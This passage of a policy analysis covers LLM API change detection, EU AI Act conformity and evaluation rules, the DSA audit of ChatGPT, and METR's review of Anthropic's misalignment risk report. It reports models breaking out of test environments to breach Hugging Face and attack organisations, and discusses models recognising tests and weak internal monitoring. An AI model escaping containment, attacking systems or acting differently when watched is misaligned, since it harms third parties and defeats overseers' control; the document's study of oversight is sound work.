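Without such a code, an outsider can collect answers on two dates and test whether they differ by more than chance would allow. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with few tokens, using prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the answer. At temperature 0 a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the answers then start with just one of the two words.

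The tester sends many very short prompts three times each, keeps those that produce more than one answer, and then collects 50 answers to each of these as a reference. On later dates, the tester sends the prompts again and raises an alarm if a word has appeared in the answers or disappeared from them.

If the tie is exact and the answers are independent, an unchanged model will give the same word in all of *n* new answers with probability 2 × (1/2)^*n*. With three answers to one prompt, the false alarm rate is 25%, or about 91 a year with daily checks. With ten answers, it is 0.2%, or fewer than one a year. The rate is higher when the tie is uneven. If one word comes up 70% of the time, ten answers give a false alarm about 3% of the time. The test almost never misses a real change to a single word, because the 50 reference answers are nearly certain to include both words. It cannot detect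 a change that leaves the tie unchanged.

Chauvin and colleagues reduce false alarms by averaging the difference over five prompts with three answers each. They tested this on nine small open-weight models they had altered by known amounts. A randomly chosen altered model looked more changed than a randomly chosen unaltered one 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best method that used only prompts and answers reached 88% and would cost $67 a year.

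They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. If every service changed at that rate, only about 7% would go a year unchanged. The true share is probably higher, because some services change repeatedly and others hardly at all. The services sampled were also inexpensive and may not be typical of the leading chatbots.

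Testers can instead compare whole answers, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that one such test often missed changes to smaller models and could report a change when the same model ran on different software. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs a developer interface where the tester can set the temperature, which consumer apps seldom offer. A regulator may also need legal protection, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

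An alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may have nothing to do with safety. To check, the regulator should keep the questions and answers from each round and ask the service the same questions again after an alarm, because new questions alone could change the score. If the failure rate has risen from 1% to 3%, about 770 independent answers from each date give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, the same chance requires about 7,800 from each date. For rare failures, the regulator should therefore treat the old result as expired after an alarm, even if a small retest finds no difference.

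## The EU's conformity assessment for high-risk AI: where test results fit

The EU's AI Act requires more than New York City's one audit a year. The provider of a high-risk system must compile a file of evidence, including test results, before the first sale, keep it current, and sign a declaration that the system meets the law.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT do not go through the conformity assessment in ordinary use, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. High-risk purposes include hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and influencing votes. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. A lender that adapts a general chatbot to help judge who is creditworthy becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though another company built the model. In the UK, parliamentarians asked in November 2026 for product-style checks on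 chatbots.

### What goes into the file

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current requirements. The lender must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them through design as far as is feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The lender must continue this work throughout the system's life and account for what it learns after release.

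Testing is part of risk management. Before the sale, the lender must test the chatbot against suitable metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance for the chatbot's purpose. Unlike China's standard, the Act lets the provider choose the pass mark, and an outsider needs the file to find out what it was.

The test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. For example, questions about American credit scores would be a poor test of a system that advises Dutch borrowers.

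The system must also be designed to record events automatically and to reach and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, the metric used to measure it, and the circumstances that could reduce it.

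The technical documentation must cover all of this and include dated and signed test reports. The lender also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for tasks such as handling changes, reporting serious incidents and deciding how often to test. An outsider can learn something about the chatbot's accuracy and resistance to attack by questioning it, but not whether those procedures exist or where the training data came from.

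### Who checks the file, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes two basic routes. In internal control, the provider checks its own quality system and documentation without outside involvement. In the other route, a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority, checks them. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, the notified body must run its own.

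| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and voting | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

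So no outsider has to review the lender's file before the chatbot goes on sale. The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to uses like this one. A manufacturer of a regulated product may also be able to avoid an outside assessment, only if the law governing that product allows it and the manufacturer has applied official standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

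The European Union set these dates in July 2026, a month before the duties for the listed uses had been due to start, so as of December 2026 no provider has to complete an assessment yet. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A chatbot may not keep this exemption for long. Three of the four models that Facchini audited in 2025 were no longer available a year later, and a provider that has to switch to a successor model will probably find it hard to argue that its system's design has not changed significantly.

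After the assessment, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for compliance. It adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is digital, and for most listed uses it enters the system in an EU database. It must keep the documents for ten years. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its number follows the mark. A buyer who sees a CE mark without a number on an AI credit adviser can therefore tell that the provider assessed its own product.

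### Standards that carry a presumption

A provider can show compliance more easily by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed such a standard, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the requirements the standard covers. Conforming to a cybersecurity standard, for example, would not create a presumption that the system meets requirements on bias.

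These standards are late. The European Commission cited their absence in its 2025 proposal to amend the Act, along with delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies. The amending regulation of July 2026 still gave the delay in standards as a reason for the new dates. If the standards bodies miss their deadline, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity. ETSI, one of those bodies, has published a specification for continuous auditing, but Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Governance-as-Code* that it is not a harmonised standard and does not define which changes to a language model should prompt a new check.

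Until official standards or specifications exist, the provider of a biometric system has to use a notified body. The lender can still do its own assessment, but it has to set out in its quality system how it will make sure the chatbot complies without them.

A harmonised standard could prescribe a test and a pass mark, and a provider's result on that test would then help to establish the presumption of conformity. A regulator's own list of questions has no such status, however good it is. The Act also presumes that a provider's data suit the setting where people will use the system if the provider trained and tested the system on data reflecting that setting. A clean result on a regulator's list cannot trigger this second presumption, which depends on the training data as well as the test data.

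### After the sale

The provider must keep monitoring the system under a plan that forms part of the technical documentation, and use what it learns to update its risk assessment. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for these plans. The provider must also keep the automatic logs it controls, normally for at least six months. An authority that makes a reasoned request can see the documentation and the logs, which would let it compare its own test results with real use.

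National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises many systems where one company or group makes both the model and the system, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises and order a company to explain its system. If the company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The lender built its chatbot on another company's model, so the national authority would normally supervise it.

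A regulator's repeated test is one tool of market surveillance at this stage. The accuracy figure in the instructions gives the regulator something definite to check. If the lender declares 98% accuracy, the regulator should expect about 20 errors on 1,000 independent questions like those behind that figure. Chance alone would produce 25 or more errors in about 15% of such tests, but 40 or more in fewer than one in 10,000. Forty errors would therefore be strong evidence that the declared figure is wrong or out of date.

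### When a change requires a new assessment

The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change after the sale counts as one if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the requirements and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment.

If a system keeps learning, the provider can describe the expected changes and their effect on performance in the original file. Changes that match the description do not count as substantial. For example, the lender could write that the chatbot will learn from new cases every week and stay above 97% accuracy. An update that lowered accuracy to 94% would fall outside that description.

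The Act has no special rule for a model that its maker replaces, so the general definition applies. The lender has to find out whether the new model affects compliance, which it can hardly do without testing. A line in the file reserving the right to switch models would probably not make a switch count as planned, because nobody can describe in advance how an unreleased model will perform.

Paul and Nandy read the definition more narrowly. In one of their examples, a company rebuilds the collection of documents that its chatbot consults, and the rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. They infer that the company needs no new assessment because the model is unchanged. That inference is doubtful, since the definition does not depend on whether the model changed, and an error rate that more than doubles may well affect compliance with the accuracy requirement. Elsewhere they make the more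 defensible claim that such changes do not clearly cross the threshold.

The lender also needs its supplier to tell it about changes. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the lender needs to comply, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. None of the contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model, so the lender would have to negotiate for more than the usual terms.

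If a company's general chatbot becomes the basis of someone else's high-risk system, that company must also share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing. The company is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and many providers may prefer to include that restriction.

A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for the listed uses and five for products. A service that changes its model every two months would do so 24 times in four years. The certificate would then be no more reliable than the provider's judgement about which of those changes were substantial.

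### Can a clean test replace part of the assessment?

A regulator's test can support the provider's case if the system passes, or help rebut it if the system fails, but it doesn't replace any step of the ordinary conformity assessment. The provider's declaration covers every requirement, including several that nobody can check by questioning a chatbot. The AI Act also requires testing before sale, against thresholds set in advance, so a regulator's tests of a deployed service come too late to meet that requirement.

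Public authorities do have a part in pre-sale approval in three special cases:

- For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.
- The AI Office is responsible for outside assessments and tests of the high-risk systems it supervises, though it must delegate the work to notified bodies.
- An authority can allow a system onto its national market before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life. It must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, and the permission lasts only while the provider finishes the procedure.

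In all three cases, someone has to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A good score on a list of questions could inform that judgement but would not be enough on its own.

The Act gives no particular weight to a regulator's test that finds no problems with a live service, but it seems safe to infer that the results can support a provider's claim of compliance. A provider must be able to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, and nothing in the requirements stops it from offering the regulator's results as evidence of accuracy or robustness. It could also add them to its monitoring records and use them in a later assessment.

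The Act deals more directly with bad test results. A provider with reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and a list of dangerous answers from a regulator would surely be such a reason. A notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the fault in time. An authority can also order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. A failed test could presumably also rebut the presumption of conformity that comes from following a harmonised standard, although the article on standards does not state this. A single wrong answer will seldom be enough, because the Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy.

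### Forty-three automated checks

Paul and Nandy turned the Act's technical requirements into 43 checks that software runs before each release and while the system is in use. Each check ends in a pass or a fail and leaves a record linked to the relevant article. One compares the chatbot's current document collection with the version the company assessed, and calls for a reassessment if they differ. Another tests resistance to attacks against this pass mark:

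pass mark = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated decline)

If the provider claims in its file that the system resists 95% of attacks, the provider tolerates a decline of three percentage points, and published benchmarks suggest a floor of 90%, the pass mark is 92%. The software records all three inputs so that an assessor can dispute them. It also checks that the pass mark is no lower than the floor, but a mark calculated with this formula will always pass that check.

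The researchers tried the software on two company systems. One was an advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day and fell in the high-risk category for credit. A manual audit of it took 72 hours and confirmed eight problems. The software found the same eight with 18 hours of work, 14 of which people spent reviewing the failures. A third of the examples used to fine-tune the model had no recorded source. The wording of the advice varied with the user's apparent background, and 8% of the test attacks got the chatbot to give prohibited advice.

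The match with the audit is encouraging, but it covers only two systems. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that what counts as a failure depends on their reading of the Act. They do not report how many false alarms the software raised, or whether they wrote the checks before they knew the audit's findings. The checks also leave out the quality management system, the assessment procedure and registration, so a system could pass all 43 without conforming to the Act.

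At least one of the software's checks seems to measure a sample's share of the total, although its size matters much more. The company reviewed 50 answers, or 0.4% of a day's total, and the software flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If that means that 5% of answers are bad, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92% of the time, and a sample of 59 would do so 95% of the time.

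### A pass with an outdated risk file

If the high-risk duties had already applied, the same chatbot could have passed a regulator's test while its provider was breaking the law. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks, and the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. On a regulator's test of 500 similar, independent questions with a pass mark of 95%, the chatbot would have passed about 99% of the time before the rebuilds and about 4% of the time after them.

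Suppose the chatbot passes the regulator's test before the first rebuild. The regulator then asks for the risk file. The file lists 14 risks, but none concerns the model's ability to reason through regulations in several steps, which it gained in fine-tuning. The company also has no procedure for reviewing the risks when it changes the documents or the chatbot's instructions.

The company is breaking its duty to manage risk throughout the system's life, whatever the chatbot scored. The regulator can order it to update the file and can seek a fine, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Making a substantial modification without a new assessment would be a separate breach.

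The company can still use the clean test as evidence that the chatbot was accurate on that date. It might also argue that the fine should be lower because the lapse had not yet done any harm. But the outdated file gives the regulator good reason to doubt that the result will last, because nobody at the company is checking how each rebuild changes the answers. The regulator should ask when the next rebuild is due and repeat the test right after it.

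## EU checks after release: Commission evaluations and the yearly audit of ChatGPT

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have their own duties under the AI Act. The models do not go through the conformity procedure for high-risk systems or need any certification before release. After release, the European Commission can question the providers and, on certain grounds, test the models. In August 2026 it also placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which requires a yearly independent audit.

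### Separate duties for general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must document the model, even if the provider is based outside the EU. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, which the AI Act calls systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, models that escape human control, and disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials.

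These duties concern how a provider manages risk. They set no maximum failure rate, so the Commission cannot judge compliance just by counting bad answers.

### What an Article 92 evaluation can demand

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may test a model to check whether its provider is complying, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also test the most advanced models to investigate their systemic risks, particularly after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel has up to 60 members and can issue an alert by simple majority, stating its reasons and the relevant facts.

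Whichever ground applies, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can run the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

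The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the access that the Commission can request when it evaluates a model. This includes the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, and to have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider may not hamper it with technical restrictions.

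The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which determine the failures an evaluator can realistically find. If each answer takes ten seconds and the evaluator can send only one prompt at a time, 3,000 answers take about eight hours and 300,000 take 35 days.

Another rule lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the evaluation, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. That should keep the provider from learning the questions and patching the answers before the next round. The provider still knows about the evaluation, because it has received a request with reasons and knows which connection the Commission is using. The Commission would therefore still need answers from ordinary accounts to check that it was getting the same treatment as the public.

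When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with that provider or another in at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A total ban would be hard to apply because people who know how to test these models have often worked with the companies that make them. The provider can submit a reasoned objection to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

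The regulation does not provide for periodic testing. None of its 15 articles sets an interval, a test list or a pass mark, and every request for access must include a reason. But the regulation does not limit an evaluation to one round, and the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks a binding commitment, the measures the Commission requested turn out not to work, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The Commission would often have to test again to find out whether any of these had happened.

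The AI Office is seeking expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If that means evaluators would work inside a company for some time, it could bring EU practice closer to continuous checking.

### Proceedings and the right to reply

An evaluation can lead to proceedings for a fine, but the Commission can use its powers of investigation without opening proceedings first. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. For this, there must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and the Commission must make an initial finding that the provider has broken the law.

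Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It also receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed.

The Commission normally lets a limited number of named outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company see its unredacted file, except for the Commission's internal documents. They may not share the contents with the company. This is a sensible way to handle secret test questions, because an outside expert could check whether 40 supposedly dangerous answers really were dangerous without the provider's engineers seeing the prompts. The Commission can withhold a document from these experts only in exceptional circumstances.

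The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. A request for information or for access to a model restarts this period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. Regulators should keep their prompts, answers and grades for at least ten years, because a test from 2026 could still be evidence in 2036, when the tested model will probably be unavailable.

### Enforcement so far

Two incidents dominated the first months. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters).

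The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

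In October the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

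On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So as of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened an Article 92 evaluation of either company over these incidents and had announced none of any other provider.

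If the replies are insufficient, the Commission could conduct an evaluation on the compliance ground. A qualified alert from the panel would support an evaluation on the other ground, but the panel's October meeting does not show that it has issued one.

Some legal experts doubt the Commission's apparent view that the Act covers both incidents, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's case is stronger if the models involved were already on the market at the time. If they were not, it would probably have to show that the incidents reveal a fault in how the company manages the risks of models it does sell.

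A regulator that questioned ChatGPT and Claude every week through ordinary accounts could have missed both incidents, because they took place in the companies' own test environments, where customers could not see them.

The EU may find it easier to get access to a model now than before August. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. The outlet also quoted the lawyer Elisabetta Righini, who said that blocking an evaluation is itself punishable by a fine. The Office is also limited by its staffing. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. That is probably too few to run a large test of every model each month, even if the law required it.

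### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function.

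The law firm Burges Salmon says the Commission treats ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", a generative AI system that works as a search engine because it can search the web in response to prompts. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties apply to the search function. It is less clear whether they apply when ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer without searching. An auditor could reasonably say that such an answer lies outside the designated service, although the user may not know or care whether a search took place.

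OpenAI has to assess the systemic risks of the service every year, and also before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They include illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI then has to reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

| Step | Date |
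|---|---|
| Designation | 31 August 2026 |
| Duties begin, and with them the first audit period | Four months after notification, by January 2027 |
| First audit report due | Within a year of that, by about January 2028 |
| Publication | Three months after the audit, so by about April 2028 |

The public may therefore have to wait until spring 2028 for an audit of answers that ChatGPT gave in January 2027. If OpenAI changed the model every two months, it would have done so about seven times by then.

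### What the auditor has to do

OpenAI chooses and hires the auditor, who must be independent. According to the recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a provider should avoid a firm that has sold it related services, even one-off tests of its content moderation. The auditor can demand access to staff, premises, computer systems and test environments, and to all the data needed for the audit, including personal data. The provider must also hand over its past and present measurements of how well its controls work.

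Evidence under the regulation includes documents, databases, interviews and tests. The auditor must always test the provider's internal controls, which are the measures the provider uses to ensure that it complies. For a chat function built on a language model, the recitals advise starting with these controls and choosing further tests based on the controls' strength.

The binding articles of the European Commission's rules require an auditor to test compliance with an obligation directly only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks tests are necessary. The recitals recommend that audits of algorithmic systems include tests, possibly adversarial ones on the live service, but recitals only help to interpret the law. An auditor who found OpenAI's controls convincing could therefore perhaps approve them without sending ChatGPT many prompts. I think that would be a poor audit, because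 even OpenAI struggles to predict how ChatGPT will behave.

For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- Positive: the provider has complied.
- Positive with comments: it has complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the provider's benchmarks.
- Negative: it has not complied.

If the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on any one of the provider's legal obligations, the overall opinion on them is negative. This is stricter than China's overall pass mark, which a model can meet by scoring well on some risks while failing completely on others. However, risk assessment is one obligation covering many risks, so the auditor still has to judge whether a poor analysis of one risk, such as the risk to elections, makes the whole assessment inadequate.

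A bigger weakness is that the provider influences the audit criteria, which the auditor defines using information that includes the provider's own benchmarks. If OpenAI's benchmark for harmful advice to minors were lenient, the auditor could find that the company had met it and add a critical remark. The result would be "positive with comments", which many readers would take for a pass with minor reservations.

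### Reasonable assurance

The auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance" for any conclusion, positive or negative. The regulation defines this as high but not absolute and gives no percentage. An auditor who cannot reach that level has to explain why in the report.

The regulation tells auditors to consider three risks. Inherent risk comes from the service itself and the way people use it. Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks miss a problem, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often multiply the three:

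audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

This formula, which the regulation does not prescribe, shows how trust in a company's controls can replace some testing. Suppose an auditor wants at most a 5% chance that a serious fault exists and goes unnoticed. The auditor puts the chance of such a fault at 80% and expects the company's controls to miss half of these faults. The chance that a fault exists and gets past the controls is then 40%, so the audit can miss one in eight of those faults and stay within the 5% limit. If the fault spoils 1% of answers, a random sample of 207 answers will include at least one bad answer about seven times in eight. An auditor who gave the controls no credit would need a sample of 276.

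Those 69 extra answers take little work, so the auditor has little reason to rely on controls to avoid them. The sample size depends far more on how small a fault the auditor wants to find. To find one that spoils 0.1% of answers, even an auditor who trusts the controls needs about 2,080. The audit report must state, in numbers or words, the "materiality threshold", which is the regulation's term for the point at which errors would affect the conclusion. Two auditors could both claim 95% confidence even if one looked only for faults ten times as large as those the other looked for.

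### Sampling a service that keeps changing

The delegated regulation sets no minimum sample size, but it requires the auditor to choose a sample that represents the service over the whole audit period, without interference from the provider. The auditor has to consider changes to the service, personalisation, and groups such as minors and minorities, and must justify the sample size and method in the report. A good test needs both exact numbers of questions, which China's standard gives, and the justification that the EU rules require.

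An auditor needs a larger representative sample if the chatbot changes during the year. If the model changes every two months, a year's audit covers six versions. Suppose the auditor collects 3,000 answers, spread evenly over the six versions, and finds no failures. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the average failure rate on such prompts over the year is below 0.1%. Each version has only 500 answers, so the upper limit for any one version is 0.6%. To establish a limit of 0.1% for each version, the auditor would need 18,000 answers without a failure.

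The auditor also has to collect those answers while each version is running. Some versions may be gone by the end of the year, and the auditor would then have to rely on logs and the company's old measurements. Regular sampling during the year avoids this problem and is worth writing into the audit contract.

The regulation's definition of a "misstatement" includes any error or misrepresentation, intentional or not, in the test environment that the provider supplies. An auditor who uses a special copy of ChatGPT should therefore check that it behaves like the public one.

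### How a regulator's repeated test could be used

| | AI Act evaluation | Digital Services Act audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A general-purpose model | A designated service |
| When it happens | When the AI Office has a legal ground | At least once a year |
| Who does it | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | A firm the provider hires |
| Main evidence | The provider's information and tests of the model | Internal controls, records, interviews and some tests |
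| Who must do what | The provider gives access, and the Commission must prove a breach | The provider assesses its risks and opens its records, and the auditor must support every conclusion |

Testing through ordinary accounts suits the audit better because it measures the whole product, including its filters and search. An Article 92 evaluation concerns the model, which may behave quite differently without the filters. The AI Office would need to distinguish the model from the service before attributing the service's failures or the filters' successes to the model.

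Under the AI Act, bad results from a national regulator's tests could prompt the scientific panel to issue an alert. They could also show that a provider's reply to the AI Office was insufficient. If a company wrote that its model almost never gave a certain kind of dangerous answer, but a sound test found such answers in 4% of cases, the Office would have good reason to ask for access to the model.

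That result would still not prove a breach by itself. The duty to reduce risk mainly requires a company to take suitable measures, so one that had reported the 4% and was working on a fix would be in a much better position than one that had never measured it.

Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor with reasonable doubts must run direct tests, and bad results from a regulator's tests could raise such doubts. The regulation's examples of outside warnings are mostly official reports and guidance, but they are not exhaustive, and an auditor could hardly ignore a regulator's list of dangerous answers. The Commission can also use the results itself, since the recitals describe audits as only one of several sources for supervision. It can therefore investigate even after a positive audit opinion.

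Clean results can count as audit evidence too, if they are relevant, sufficient and reliable. They are most useful when they cover versions that no longer exist. They can also help the auditor compare how the provider addressed a risk before and after a safety measure. A regulator that tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI added a filter could supply both results, though the auditor would still have to examine the company's controls.

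Voting advice would be a good place to start. The Dutch interior minister wrote that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids, but from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT's search function poses to elections. If the Dutch authority repeats its test after that, it could send the results to the Commission and to OpenAI's auditor. The authority should record whether ChatGPT searched the web for each answer, so that OpenAI cannot dismiss the findings as based on answers from outside the designated service.

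## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: what internal evidence adds

A regulator that questions a public chatbot does not learn how the company uses its models in-house, or whether staff would notice a model working against them. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, published a review of Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way. METR had read a non-public version of the company's report.

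### The claim and METR's verdict

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the previous report had rated it "very low".

Anthropic built its argument from eight claims. It thought its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It thought severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of its tests. If a model were misaligned in this way without anyone knowing, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also thought customers' use of its models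 was less likely to lead to catastrophic harm than its own use, which customers cannot observe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

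The reason for concluding that a model is safe determines how long that conclusion will hold. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, a more capable successor may not be safe, even if the company trains and monitors it the same way. An argument based on well-tested safeguards might carry over to the next model, though someone would still have to check that it does.

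METR could also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which testers could not have learned by prompting Claude, however many times they tried.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so METR did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method after hearing the company's comments, but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's report had already listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

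### What METR found in other reviews

In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

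METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because its own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. In this case, access to internal material exposed a weak argument, but outside testing did more to support the conclusion.

In November METR published a much deeper review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public risk report had said that the speed-up was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but a reader could just as easily have taken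 it to mean 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

Readers of the November work have to take more on trust than readers of the October review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions affected them.

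### Four levels of access

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | How the public product answers | In-house models, past incidents and the reasons for an answer |
| Records and documents | The company's tests, incidents and reasoning | Anything the company did not record or hand over |
| Model internals | Abilities that refusals conceal, and signs of how the model reached an answer | How staff use the model and respond to warnings |
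| Staff and workplace | Whether people follow the written procedures | Faults that nobody in the company has noticed |

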